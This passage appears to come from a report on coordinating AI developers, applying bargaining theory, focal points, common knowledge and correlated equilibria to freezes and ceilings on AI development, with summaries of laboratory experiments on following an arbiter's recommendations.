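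The result depends on the relative scale of the two sides' payoffs. Suppose the leader's payoffs are only 40% as large, so that the agreements are worth (4.8, 1) and (1.6, 4). The leader's preferences are unchanged, and the product rule still selects the even agreement. But the square roots now add up to about 3.19 for the lopsided agreement and 3.26 for the even one, so Dong and Zhang's method reverses its choice. Someone using this method to advise two governments would need to know how many points of payoff to one equal a point to the other, and no obvious measurement could settle that.

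The simple rule does not extend to three developers. Dong and Zhang give an example in which the payoffs are (16, 1, 1) under one agreement and 4.41 for each player under another. The sum of the square roots of the payoffs is higher under the equal agreement (6.3 against 6), but the path leads to the unequal one.

### Power, time and the choice of terms

Bargaining power often decides the terms of international agreements. Stephen Krasner argued this in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), using agreements on matters such as radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Countries with advanced communications industries preferred to allocate frequencies and orbits to whoever came first, while developing countries wanted some reserved for them. Almost any arrangement was better than interference between signals, so the dispute was mainly about who would get the better deal.

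Krasner described three ways to use power in such a dispute. A state may be able to decide who takes part, set the rules (including who moves first), or change the other side's payoffs. The leader in an AI race could change the laggard's payoffs by restricting its supply of chips, which would make continued racing less attractive and a freeze easier to accept. The laggard also has some power if the leader fears its carelessness, because it can threaten to keep racing.

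The order of moves can strongly affect which agreement players reach. In a 1993 experiment that Isoni, Sugden and Zheng review, Cooper and colleagues used a battle of the sexes game in which each way of coordinating gave one player 600 points and the other 200. The players reached the first player's preferred outcome 19% of the time when they moved simultaneously, and 62% when the first player moved first, even though the second player did not learn what the first had chosen. They reached it 96% of the time when the first player could send a non-binding message. The proposer may therefore have a large advantage, and both sides in an AI negotiation will want that role.

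James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that states can enforce an agreement more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats loses years of cooperation. But a long future also makes the terms more important, so each state has more reason to hold out for better ones.

The example of the leader and the laggard illustrates the second effect. Suppose the favoured side gets 6 a year and the other gets 4. A side that holds out for one more year gives up 4 now for a chance at an extra 2 in every later year. If the agreement would last another four years, holding out is worthwhile only if the other side is at least 50% likely to give way. If it would last another 20 years, a 10% chance is enough.

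The required chance is higher when delay is dangerous. If each extra year of racing carries a 10% chance of a disaster that wipes out all later payoffs, the required chance in the 20-year case rises from 10% to about 33%. A shared danger gives both sides a reason to settle sooner, but it doesn't determine which should concede.

A shorter agreement would also make the terms less important. The leader might accept a ceiling for two years that it would refuse for 20. But a side that expects the agreement to end soon has less to lose by breaking it.

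### Why greater intelligence would not remove the conflict

Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that intelligence would not be enough for more capable negotiators, or AI systems acting for them, to find a solution. He wrote the article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict involving advanced AI. He calls the difficulty a mixed-motive coordination problem and illustrates it with the battle of the sexes.

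Torges gives the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when two governments came close to a nuclear war that both would have considered a catastrophe. He thinks even superintelligent versions of Kennedy and Khrushchev could not have been certain of avoiding it. Two very able parties may judge an offer by different but reasonable rules, such as maximising the total gain or dividing it equally, and each can apply its own rule well without knowing which rule the other will use. In the example with payoffs of (12, 1) and (4, 4), a leader using Dong and Zhang's method and a laggard using Harsanyi and Selten's would fail to agree even if both calculated correctly.

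Torges suggests that a party might commit itself to refusing unfair offers, even when refusal means war, because a party that accepts everything is easy to exploit. An AI system could acquire such a commitment in training or by imitating people. People also differ in what they consider fair. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Torges cites research by Henrich and colleagues in which average offers ranged from 25% to 57% across 15 small-scale societies, compared with 42% to 48% among Western university students.

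The two sides could first try to agree on a rule for choosing an agreement, but every rule favours someone, so they would disagree over the rule too. Torges describes this as "incompatibility problems all the way down". He grants that advanced systems might reason their way to principles both sides could accept, but sees no guarantee that developers will build systems inclined to do so.

He is more hopeful about present-day developers, because they know less about how an agreement would affect them. If neither side can tell whom a rule will favour, both mainly want to agree on something, and talking may be enough. Ignorance does little to ease a dispute over a freeze, because the leader knows that a freeze protects its lead. It may help more with rules for situations that have not arisen, such as how to revise a limit in ten years' time, when the present laggard might be ahead. Crawford and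 colleagues' ten-cent result suggests that even a small advantage can make agreement harder if both sides can see who has it.

Torges also suggests institutions that bring several issues into one negotiation, so that a side that concedes on one issue can gain on another. In the example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, moving from a freeze to a ceiling lowers the leader's payoff by about 0.13 per unit of time and raises the laggard's by about 0.22. If the laggard paid the leader 0.17, both would be better off than under a freeze. They would still disagree about the size of the payment, since the leader would want nearly 0.22 and the laggard would want to pay little more than 0.13, but that gap is smaller than what either side originally had at stake.

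## How a public announcement changes what everyone expects

A third party can sometimes end a stand-off between developers just by naming an outcome, even if it has no money and no power to punish. Suppose the leading developer wants a freeze, a trailing one wants a ceiling, and each expects the other to accept whatever limit a certain scientific body names. Each then does best by accepting that limit, even though one of them gains less.

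The effect of an announcement is easiest to see when the developers agree on the best outcome and only doubt each other. In the stag hunt from the first section, where *T* is 3, a developer paces if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will. Suppose the body announces that both should pace. A's payoffs stay the same, and A already knew that mutual pacing was better, but its estimate of how likely B is to pace may change. Suppose A thinks B is 90% likely to pace if it heard the announcement and 40% likely if it didn't. If *h* is the probability that B heard, A's estimate is 0.9*h* + 0.4(1 − *h*), which reaches two-thirds when *h* is about 53%.

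The 90% figure also needs a justification. B is in the same position as A, so it will follow the announcement only if it thinks A heard it and will follow. When the body makes the announcement to both together, A hears it, sees B hear it, and sees that B has noticed A listening. Each can then expect the other to follow, so pacing is the best choice for each.

The expectation that an announcement will be ignored is also self-fulfilling. If each developer expects the other to ignore it, each does best to ignore it and race. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. An announcement can therefore select an outcome only if the listeners expect one another to follow it.

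A developer that makes the announcement itself has an extra problem, which Robert Aumann described in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). If developer A races, it gets 3 when developer B paces and 2 when B races, so A wants B to pace whatever A intends to do. A would promise to pace either way, so B learns nothing from the promise. An outsider that gains nothing when only one side paces has no such motive to mislead.

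### Where the expectation comes from

The philosopher David Lewis explained in *Convention* (1969) how one event can support an endless chain of "A knows that B knows that A knows". On his account, an event makes a fact common knowledge in a group if everyone has reason to believe that the event happened, the event gives everyone reason to believe that the others have such reason too, and it indicates the fact to everyone. An announcement in a full room meets these conditions. Nobody present has to think through the levels, because the definition requires only that they have reason to believe each one.

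Lewis thought that people form matching expectations through agreement, salience and precedent. An announcement makes one outcome salient, and if people followed the same speaker last time, precedent also supports it.

Michael Chwe, a political scientist, argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that ceremonies and mass media serve partly to create common knowledge. Apple introduced the Macintosh in 1984 with a commercial during the Super Bowl, the American football final. The machine was incompatible with most others, so buyers wanted other people to buy it too, and everyone who saw the commercial knew that millions of others were watching. Chwe found that companies selling such goods tended to pay more per viewer to advertise on popular programmes. This fits his theory, but popular programmes may also reach people whom advertisers can't easily find elsewhere.

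Richard McAdams applied the idea of focal points to law in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000). When traffic lights fail and a bystander steps into the junction to direct cars, drivers obey, although the bystander can't fine anyone. A driver who ignores the signals risks hitting one who follows them. McAdams argues that law works partly in the same way, alongside penalties and people's respect for the law. His theory covers situations where people want to coordinate, such as a stag hunt.

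The game theorist Roger Myerson argues that an arbiter's authority is itself a focal point. Drivers follow one bystander directing traffic, and not another shouting from the pavement, because they expect other drivers to do the same. The choice of whom to heed is therefore another coordination game with several equilibria. Two developers could heed a regulator, an academy of sciences or one respected individual, but none of these would help if only one developer listened. A body can't give itself authority by claiming it, and it can lose authority while keeping all its legal powers if the parties stop expecting one another to listen.

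### The electronic mail game

Ariel Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) gives a reason to doubt that private messages can reassure a rival as well as a public statement can. Here is a version of the game with the report's two developers.

Developer A tests how dangerous the next generation of models will be. If the danger is low, racing is best whatever the rival does. If it is high, the developers are in the stag hunt with *T* at 3. The two cases are equally likely beforehand, and only A sees the result. When the danger is high, A's computer automatically emails B, B's computer confirms, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until an email gets lost. Each email has a 1% chance of getting lost, so the computers send 100 emails on average. Each developer sees how many its own computer sent and then chooses whether to pace.

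1. If B receives nothing, the danger is about 99% likely to be low, so B races.
2. If A's computer sent one email and received no reply, either the email or the reply went astray. The email is slightly more likely to be the missing one, because B could reply only if it arrived. In that case B races, so A can be at most 49.7% sure that B will pace. It needs 67%, so it races.
3. If B's computer sent one confirmation and received nothing more, the confirmation probably went astray. A is then in the position described in step 2 and races, so B races too.
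4. The same argument applies after three emails, or thirty, or three hundred.

Both developers race even when each knows that the danger is high and knows that the other knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* gives the formal argument, with a slightly different probability for each state.

The argument works because each developer sees close to even odds that its last email arrived, and pacing in the stag hunt requires more confidence than that. If the critical belief were 45%, both could pace after a single email had arrived. Private messages fail here because racing is risk-dominant.

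Now suppose that a neutral body learns the test result and, if the danger is high, emails each developer separately. Each email again has a 1% chance of getting lost, and nobody replies. A developer that receives the email is 99% sure that its rival did too, so both can pace. The two emails don't create common knowledge in the strict sense, but they allow coordination that a hundred emails between the developers could not. With these payoffs, this works as long as no more than a third of the emails get lost. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) establishes a result of this type, with a limit on the failure rate that depends on the payoffs.

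Two chief executives can create common knowledge between them in a private phone call, because each hears what the other says. Calls between pairs don't do this for a larger group. Five developers need ten calls to connect every pair, and afterwards none of them knows what the others said in the calls it missed. *Faulty Communication* shows that Rubinstein's conclusion can still hold when players have public meetings, if they never all attend the same one.

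One objection is that nobody reasons like this. Rubinstein found it hard to believe that a player whose screen showed 17 messages would still hold back. Crawford complains that global games require longer chains of inference than people usually manage, and the same complaint applies here. If a developer expects its rival to stop reasoning after a few steps, it can expect the rival to pace after a long exchange of messages, and so has reason to pace too.

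That objection refutes the prediction that no number of emails can be enough, but it doesn't establish how many are enough, and the two developers may have different numbers in mind. If A is satisfied after three emails and B only after ten, and the exchange stops at six, A will pace its development but B won't. After a public statement, neither has to guess the other's number.

### What happens when an arbiter speaks

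Experimenters have tested the mechanism by giving players a non-binding instruction, called an assignment. In *Credible assignments in coordination games* (van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio, 1992), pairs of people played a game with three actions and three equilibria, one of which was better for both players than the other two. The experimenters projected the assignment on the wall and read it aloud. When the assignment named the best equilibrium, 98% of pairs reached it.

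The game made this fairly easy. For each equilibrium, the three researchers calculated how sure a player had to be that the other would follow the assignment, which is the same quantity as the critical belief. The best equilibrium also had the lowest critical belief, so payoff dominance and risk dominance both selected it.

Coordination may be harder in an AI race, because racing can be the safer choice. *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game* reports a test with a two-action stag hunt in which the better equilibrium was the riskier one. Most participants failed to reach that equilibrium without an assignment, but most reached it when they were given one. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2011), in *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game*, report that more than 90% of pairs succeeded with an assignment.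 A one-sentence announcement from an arbiter can therefore lead two players to the better equilibrium even when it is riskier.

Communication may improve coordination more than money does. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit describe experiments by Jordi Brandts and David Cooper in which a manager tried to raise persistently low effort in a firm of four workers. Bonuses and direct communication both helped, but communication helped more. Larger bonuses did no better than small ones, perhaps because a bonus helped mainly by leading each worker to expect the others to work harder.

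People who volunteer for an experiment are ready to follow instructions and know that the other participants are too. Developers have no such reason to trust an arbiter, so these success rates are probably close to the upper limit for developers.

### Three conditions

If the mechanism is right, an announcement should work when all the parties hear it, no speaker of equal standing contradicts it, and people have followed the speaker before.

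The first condition has the most evidence. In *Talking Ourselves to Efficiency* (2009), Ananish Chaudhuri, Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher had groups of eight play ten rounds of the minimum-effort game, with the payoffs that had led large groups to the lowest effort in 1990. Each player then wrote advice for a successor in the next group and was later paid as much as the successor earned. In one version, players saw only their own predecessor's advice. In another, they all saw the advice of the whole previous group, and in a third the experimenter also read it aloud. Advice brought groups to the best outcome only when every player received the same advice and heard it read aloud.

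Players wrote the advice themselves, so the groups that heard it aloud may also have had better advice. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit removed that possibility by writing the message themselves. They recruited 210 students for a minimum-effort game in which each player chose a number from 1.1 to 1.7 and earned the lowest number in the group minus half of their own. Everyone earned 0.85 if all chose 1.7 and 0.55 if all chose 1.1, while a player who chose 1.7 when someone else chose 1.1 earned 0.25. Some participants received a sheet telling them to choose the number that led to the best outcome, and knew that everyone had the same sheet. Others also heard an assistant read it out. In groups that stayed together, the message solved the coordination problem only when the assistant read it out.

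In the two-action stag hunt with pairs, by contrast, it made no difference whether the assignment was common knowledge or almost common knowledge. Group size may explain this. With the 1990 payoffs, a player in a group of eight must be about 91% sure that each of the other seven will follow the assignment, while a player in a pair need only be 50% sure of the other. A small doubt about whether the others read their sheets can therefore stop a group from coordinating, though it does no harm in a pair. Two governments could probably rely on letters from a body they both trust, but ten laboratories would do better to hear the announcement together in one room.

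Publicity also helps where each player is tempted to let the others contribute. In *Social Learning and Norms in a Public Goods Experiment with Inter-Generational Advice* (Chaudhuri, Graziano and Maitra), players decided how much to contribute to a common fund after receiving advice that was private, shared, or shared and read aloud. Contributions came closest to the best outcome when the experimenter read the advice aloud. Seely, Van Huyck and Battalio (2005) found in *Credible assignments can improve efficiency in laboratory public goods games* that an arbiter's assignments could also raise contributions, but they had difficulty getting players to follow an assignment to the best outcome. The games lasted several rounds, which may have helped because players could respond to one another's choices.

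The second condition is too lenient, because a rival speaker can undermine a limit without having equal standing. If one body names a limit, another names a looser one, and the critical belief is two thirds, A gives up on the stricter limit once it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will follow the second body. That body could be half as influential as the first. With five developers, each must be about 90% sure of each of the others, so roughly a one-in-ten chance that each other developer will follow the second body is enough.

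The experiments with arbiters had only one speaker, so they don't directly test whether one speaker works better than several. The nearest evidence comes from Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann, whose work Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit also review. In eight sessions of the minimum-effort game, each of nine players announced a number from 1 to 7 before choosing, and everyone saw the full distribution of announcements. In only one session did everyone choose 7 in all eight rounds, though the other sessions achieved some coordination. Nine simultaneous announcements usually left some doubt about the outcome, which a single speaker might have removed.

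As for the third condition, the arbiters in these experiments had no record to rely on, and many participants followed them anyway. So a record isn't strictly necessary, at least when the speaker already has some standing. But it matters whether the listeners can build one. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit showed players everyone's choices after each round. The message they read aloud worked in groups that stayed together, where members could see one another following it. It failed when they reshuffled the groups, and then only a bonus worked. AI developers are closer to the groups that stayed together because they face the same few rivals for years.

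A simple calculation shows how long a record a speaker might need. Suppose A starts with no idea how often B heeds the speaker and treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After B has followed all of the first *n* announcements, A's estimate that it will follow the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). One success is enough for A to pace when *T* is 3, three when *T* is 3.5, and 19 when *T* is 3.9. If B follows three announcements and ignores the fourth, the estimate falls from 80% to 67%, and it takes four more successes to restore it. Until then, A won't pace at a *T* of 3.5, so the speaker has to rebuild its record on easier requests. Success with easy requests is weaker evidence about hard ones than this calculation implies. For example, a body that has persuaded laboratories to publish their safety policies has shown little about whether they would halt a training run.

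### When everyone follows a wrong signal

An announcement that everyone follows can also lead everyone into the same mistake. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social value of public information*, studied people who want their actions to fit the facts and also to match what others do. Each person has a private estimate of the facts and sees a public one. Because everyone sees the public estimate, it is a better guide to what others will do than a private one, and people give it more weight than its accuracy justifies. An error in the public estimate pushes everyone in the same direction, unlike errors in private estimates, which vary from person to person.

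Suppose several developers are each estimating the fastest safe speed, and each cares three times as much about matching the others as about being accurate. The typical error in a publicly announced estimate is four times that in a developer's own, so the public estimate's precision (one divided by the average squared error) is one sixteenth as high. If developers cared only about accuracy, they would give the public estimate about 6% of the weight. Because they also want to match each other, they give it 20% in the model's equilibrium, and the average squared error of their chosen speeds is 28% higher than it would be without the announcement.

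The economist Lars Svensson replied in *Social Value of Public Information* (2005) that the model supports openness, because more public information is good except in very special circumstances. In the model, making a public estimate slightly more precise can do harm only if it is less than one eighth as precise as the private ones, so that its typical error is nearly three times as large. If the public and private estimates were equally precise in the example above, the announcement would reduce the average squared error by 32%. Morris, Shin and Tong answered, in a paper also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, that the 2002 article had shown that harm was possible in principle, and that Svensson had opened a debate about how large it is.

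James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, supported Morris and Shin. They found that the case against disclosure is considerably stronger when a central bank can act on the economy directly as well as make announcements. The result applies less strongly to a body that can only make announcements and can't slow AI development itself.

Svensson's reply is convincing for central banks, which often know at least as much as the public. It is less reassuring about AI, because a company that has worked with a model for months may know far more about it than an outside body. However, Morris and Shin's measure of social welfare gives no value to people matching each other's actions, while in a stag hunt both developers gain by pacing together. The risk of a harmful announcement is therefore greatest when a body with poor information declares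 where the danger begins, and smaller when the body only picks one of several limits that the developers already consider reasonable.

A body with good information may still have a reason to be vague. *Information Design in Coordination Games with Risk Dominant Equilibrium Selection* (Ebert, Kadane and colleagues, 2020) assumes that public information can bring about the better equilibrium only if players believe that it is also risk-dominant. The experiments with pairs suggest that this assumption is too pessimistic, but it may be sensible for a cautious planner. A planner who makes it does best to group some levels of danger into one message.

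In Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment, Safe is risk-dominant when the maximum risk is above about 66%. Suppose the body knows the risk is either 60% or 80%, and the players consider the two equally likely. If it publishes the exact figure, the players choose Unsafe at 60%. If it always says only that the risk is at least 60%, they work with an average of 70% and choose Safe in both cases. When the risk is 60%, choosing Safe gives each player an expected payoff of 59 instead of about 27, so even the players benefit from the missing detail. But the vaguer statement would not sway a developer whose own tests put the risk at 60%, and that developer might give less weight to the body's next statement.

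## When the disadvantaged side follows a recommendation

An arbiter's task is easiest when everyone already prefers the outcome it recommends. An authority choosing between a freeze and a common ceiling must ask one side to accept less than the other, and that side may refuse.

Drivers at a traffic light are in a similar position. Two cars approach a junction, and each driver would rather go first, but a collision would be worse for both than waiting. The driver with the red light stops, despite losing time, because the other driver has a green light and will probably keep going. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, add a foul-smelling chemical plant to this example. The driver who waits has to breathe the smell, while the other mostly escapes it. If the smell is bad enough, the waiting driver may run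 the red light and risk a collision.

### The obedience condition

Suppose a leader and a laggard can accept one of two agreements or carry on racing. Agreement L favours the leader, as a freeze might, and agreement F favours the laggard, as a ceiling might. The leader's payoff comes first:

| | Laggard accepts L | Laggard accepts F | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader accepts L | 6, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
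| Leader accepts F | 0, 0 | 3, 6 | 0, 2 |
| Leader races | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

A side that races gets 2 whatever the other does. A side that accepts an agreement the other has not accepted gets nothing.

An authority now recommends L. The obedience condition requires each side to gain by following the recommendation if it expects the other to follow. The leader gets 6 by following and 2 by racing, and the laggard gets 3 by following and 2 by racing, so the condition holds for both.

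The obedience condition assumes that each side is certain the other will comply, so it doesn't show how much doubt each side can have and still comply. If the leader thinks the laggard will comply with probability *p*, it expects 6*p* from accepting L and 2 from racing, so it complies when *p* is at least 1/3. If the laggard thinks the leader will comply with probability *p*, it expects only 3*p* from L, so it complies when *p* is at least 2/3. These thresholds are the same whether a side that rejects L would race or hold out for F.

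The laggard needs twice as much confidence as the leader that the other side will comply, but it also has better grounds for that confidence, because the leader prefers L and will comply even if it has serious doubts. The leader has to predict the behaviour of a more reluctant party but can tolerate being wrong more often.

If L gave the laggard only 1.5, no announcement could select L, because the laggard would get more by racing even if it were certain that the leader would comply. The obedience condition would hold only if the leader transferred more than 0.5 to the laggard, and even then the laggard would need to be almost certain that the leader would comply.

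### Tossing a coin

The authority could avoid taking sides by tossing a coin in public, naming L for heads and F for tails. Robert Aumann's 1974 theory of correlated equilibrium covers such recommendations. A neutral party draws a combination of actions at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and tells each player its own part. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from any instruction it might receive while the others follow theirs.

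In symbols, let μ(*a*, *b*) be the probability that the authority recommends action *a* to the leader and *b* to the laggard, and let *u*(*a*, *b*) be the leader's payoff from those actions. For every action *a* that the authority might recommend to the leader, and every alternative *a*′, the leader's condition is:

Σ μ(*a*, *b*) *u*(*a*, *b*) ≥ Σ μ(*a*, *b*) *u*(*a*′, *b*)

The sums cover every recommendation the authority might have made to the laggard at the same time. The laggard has a similar condition, using its own payoffs. When the authority simply names L, each sum has one term, and the conditions reduce to 6 ≥ 2 and 3 ≥ 2.

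The public coin toss is also a correlated equilibrium. Before the toss, each side has an expected payoff of 4.5, so neither is at a disadvantage. But once the coin has landed heads, the laggard is choosing between 3*p* and 2, as if the authority had picked L without a toss, so it still needs to be two-thirds sure that the leader will follow the recommendation.

A laggard that had to decide before the toss would need less confidence. Following the result, whatever it was, would be worth 4.5*p*, so a confidence of 4/9, or about 44%, would be enough. A laggard that is 60% confident in the leader can therefore sincerely welcome the toss beforehand and still race if it loses.

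This difference would disappear if both sides could bind themselves in advance. *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) mentions a version of the theory in which players decide whether to commit before they hear the recommendation. Commitment could support even a coin toss between two agreements, each worth 7.5 to the side it favors and 1.5 to the other, because each side would expect 4.5 before the toss. But the loser would then have a reason to back out, so the commitment would need a penalty to enforce it.

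### Recommendations given in private

An authority can sometimes achieve more by telling each side only its own recommended action. Duffy and Feltovich studied this in a game of chicken. If one player insists and the other gives way, the one who insists gets 9 and the other gets 3. If both give way, each gets 7, and if both insist, each gets 0. If a coin toss decides which player gives way, each gets 6 on average.

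Suppose a mediator instead chooses with equal probability among three outcomes: those two and the one in which both players give way. A player told to insist knows that the other has been told to give way, so insisting is worth 9 and giving way 7. A player told to give way knows only that the other is equally likely to have received either instruction, so giving way is worth 5 on average and insisting 4.5. Both players therefore gain by following their instructions, and the average payoff rises to 6.33.

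In an AI race with the payoffs of chicken, a public announcement cannot keep both sides pacing, but this arrangement would do so a third of the time. It would depend on secrecy, which rivals that spy on each other could hardly rely on. A developer that discovered its rival had also been told to pace would race and collect 9 instead of 7.

Duffy and Feltovich tested four sets of recommendations on 192 people, mostly students in Pittsburgh. Each person played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without, against changing opponents. The "good" set is the one just described. The "bad" set satisfies the obedience condition, but both players are sometimes told to insist. In the "very good" set, both players are told to give way 80% of the time. This set would pay the most if everyone followed it, but a player told to give way would earn more by insisting.

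| Recommendations | Average payoff if both follow | Obedience condition | Followed | Expected if players ignored them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 6.0 | holds | 67% | 50% |
| Good | 6.33 | holds | 73% | 53% |
| Bad | 4.8 | holds | 54% | 48% |
| Very good | 6.8 | fails | 60% | 58% |

The last column assumes that players choose at random in the proportions of the game's mixed equilibrium. This equilibrium gives each player an average of 5.4 and roughly matches how people played without recommendations.

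People largely ignored the recommendations that would have paid best, because they could not trust one another to resist the temptation to insist. They also mostly ignored the bad recommendations, although these satisfied the obedience condition. An authority therefore needs to recommend something that each party will want to follow and that is better than what they could expect without it. Even the good recommendations had a limited effect. Both players followed them in only 53% of pairs, and average earnings did not differ significantly across the four sets.

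Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024) tested a similar scheme in a much larger online experiment. They gave 2,600 people recommendations designed to maximise the group's welfare, but withheld some of the information behind them. The scheme did no better than giving people all the information, because participants did not follow the recommendations often enough. They followed them even less often when their own interests conflicted with the group's.

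### Following a message that names a loser

A lawsuit usually has a loser, so McAdams's focal-point theory of law has to hold even for people a rule disadvantages. McAdams and Nadler tested the theory with a hawk-dove game, also called chicken, in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (2003). If one player insisted and the other gave way, the first earned $2 and the second earned nothing. If both gave way, each earned $1, and if both insisted, each lost $1.

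The 95 students who played met a new opponent in each of about nine rounds. Some got no message. Others watched the experimenter use a spinner to recommend one of the two outcomes in which one player insists and the other gives way. In two further versions, a fellow student, chosen either at random or for a high score in a quiz about a recent election, wrote the recommendation on a blackboard. The experimenters secretly gave this student the messages to write, in the same random order as the spinner's.

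Without a message, 51% of players' choices matched what a message would have recommended. Compliance was 65% with the spinner, 74% with the randomly chosen student and 76% with the student who had done well in the quiz. All three increases were statistically significant. Compliance was also significantly higher with the student who had done well than with the spinner, but it did not detectably differ between the two students.

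A player told to give way earned nothing if both complied, less than the average of 50 cents in the equilibrium where everyone chooses at random. The message therefore left this player worse off than no message would have. Yet McAdams and Nadler found no significant difference in how the message affected players told to give way and players told to insist. A player who expects the other to insist does better by giving way and earning nothing than by insisting and losing a dollar.

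Only two sessions used each kind of message, so an unusually obedient group could have affected the results. The figures are also rates for individuals, but an agreement needs both sides to comply. If the two players chose independently, 65% compliance would mean that both followed the recommendation in 42% of pairs, and 76% would mean 58%.

### Why compliance differs so much between games

In some experiments, the disadvantaged side has followed recommendations more often than the advantaged side. In *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024) had 48 people play chicken for 20 rounds with recommendations that amounted to a public coin toss. Players followed 88% of recommendations to take the smaller share but only 69% of those to take the larger one. Kurz, Orland and Posadzy (2017), in *Fairness versus efficiency*, found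 a similar asymmetry in a volunteer's dilemma, where both players benefit if at least one of them bears a cost.

Anbarcı and colleagues, by contrast, found that people often refused recommendations to take the smaller of two prizes, though they nearly always followed recommendations to take the larger. Their 288 participants in Istanbul played versions of the battle of the sexes, in which one player got a larger prize than the other if they coordinated, and both got nothing if they didn't. A computer chose at random which player the recommendation would favour.

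Most of the difference makes sense once the critical beliefs are worked out from the payoffs. The table gives the confidence that each side needed in the other, followed by how often it complied:

| Game and payoffs | Favoured side needed | Favoured side followed | Disadvantaged side needed | Disadvantaged side followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken, 17 and 11 (Bone) | 75% | 69% | 25% | 88% |
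| Chicken, 9 and 3 (Duffy) | 60% | 57% | 40% | 78% |
| Battle of the sexes, 10 and 7 | 41% | 92% | 59% | 84% |
| Battle of the sexes, 13 and 7 | 35% | 87% | 65% | 79% |
| Battle of the sexes, 10 and 4 | 29% | 94% | 71% | 67% |
| Battle of the sexes, 7 and 1 | 12.5% | 91% | 87.5% | 58% |
| Battle of the sexes, 10 and 1 | 9% | 87% | 91% | 47% |
| Battle of the sexes, 13 and 1 | 7% | 92% | 93% | 41% |

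In chicken, insisting is dangerous and a favoured player who gives way may still do well, so it has a reason to back down if it doubts the other will follow the recommendation. In the battle of the sexes, giving way helps the favoured player only if the other player has rejected the recommendation and insists. Across the six battle-of-the-sexes games, the disadvantaged side's compliance falls steadily as the confidence it needs increases.

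Under agreement L, the leader must be at least 33% confident that the laggard will comply, and the laggard must be at least 67% confident that the leader will. The closest versions of the game are those with prizes of 13 and 7 or 10 and 4, in which between 67% and 79% of disadvantaged players and about nine in ten favoured players complied. If the two developers expected similar behaviour from each other, both would have enough confidence to comply. That is encouraging, though students playing for a few liras had much less to lose by following a computer's recommendation.

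Recommendations probably helped even when the prizes were 13 and 1. If players chose independently, the compliance rates imply that 42% of pairs coordinated, compared with 30% without recommendations. In Crawford and colleagues' experiment, where pairs had only a label to guide them, even small differences in payoffs reduced the share of pairs that coordinated to below half.

### Doubt or resentment?

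A laggard that refuses L may doubt that the leader will comply, or it may resent getting half as much as the leader. An authority would need to respond differently in each case. Reassurance addresses doubt, but a laggard that finds the terms intolerable will reject them even if it is certain that the leader will comply.

Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended play and correlated equilibria*, separated the two explanations by replacing some of the players with robots. In their hawk-dove game, if one player insisted and the other gave way, the first got 48 and the second got 9. If both gave way, each got 39. People playing against other people were reluctant to follow certain recommendations, although according to Duffy and Feltovich they still followed about 80% overall. They became willing to follow those recommendations when they knew their opponent was a robot that always complied.

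People might have followed the recommendations only because nobody resents a robot's earnings. So in one version Cason and Sharma paid the robot's earnings to another participant, and people still followed the recommendations. Cason and Sharma concluded that the failures came from uncertainty about what others would do, not from social preferences such as a dislike of earning less than someone else.

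However, their payoffs made the incentive to comply unusually sensitive to doubt. A player told to give way could expect exactly 21 from either action if the other player was certain to comply. The obedience condition therefore held only with equality, and a small doubt about the other player's compliance was enough to make insisting more attractive.

Anbarcı and colleagues put more weight on resentment. Their model subtracts α units of satisfaction for every unit the other player is ahead, where α varies from person to person. Under agreement L, the laggard is 3 units behind, so L is worth 3 − 3α to it. The laggard prefers racing if α is above 1/3, however much it trusts the leader. Fehr and Schmidt, who proposed this way of measuring aversion to inequality, estimated that about 40% of people have an α above 1/2, which is high enough to reject L.

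Resentment and doubt would each produce the steady fall in compliance across the six battle-of-the-sexes games, because in these games both explanations depend on the ratio between the two prizes. In two of the games, however, even a player with no feelings about fairness had good reason to refuse, because refusing was more profitable. When the prizes were 10 and 1, favoured players complied 87% of the time, so a disadvantaged player could expect 0.87 liras from complying and 1.30 from refusing. Refusing was also slightly more profitable when the prizes were 13 and 1.

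But doubt about whether the favoured player will comply can't explain every refusal. In another part of the experiment, one player in each pair could decide whether to ask for recommendations. When that player asked and the prizes were 10 and 1, favoured players complied 98% of the time. Complying was then worth 0.98 liras to the disadvantaged player and refusing 0.18, yet half still refused. They may have remembered earlier rounds in which favoured players were less reliable, or preferred getting nothing to getting a tenth of what the other player got. Doubt probably explains most refusals when the terms are moderately unequal, while resentment matters more when the terms are extremely unequal.

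### Whether a fair procedure helps

Kurz and colleagues tested whether a fair procedure makes the disadvantaged player more willing to accept an unequal result. They varied how likely each player was to receive the recommendation to volunteer. Recommendations improved the overall outcome even when one player was more likely than the other to bear the cost of volunteering. Anbarcı and colleagues summarise the result as showing that a fair procedure had little effect on whether people followed the recommendations.

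McAdams and Nadler's results support the same conclusion. Participants complied less with the spinner, though it was visibly impartial, than with either student at the blackboard. People may give more weight to a recommendation that seems to come from someone's judgement, even if they know a lottery selected that person.

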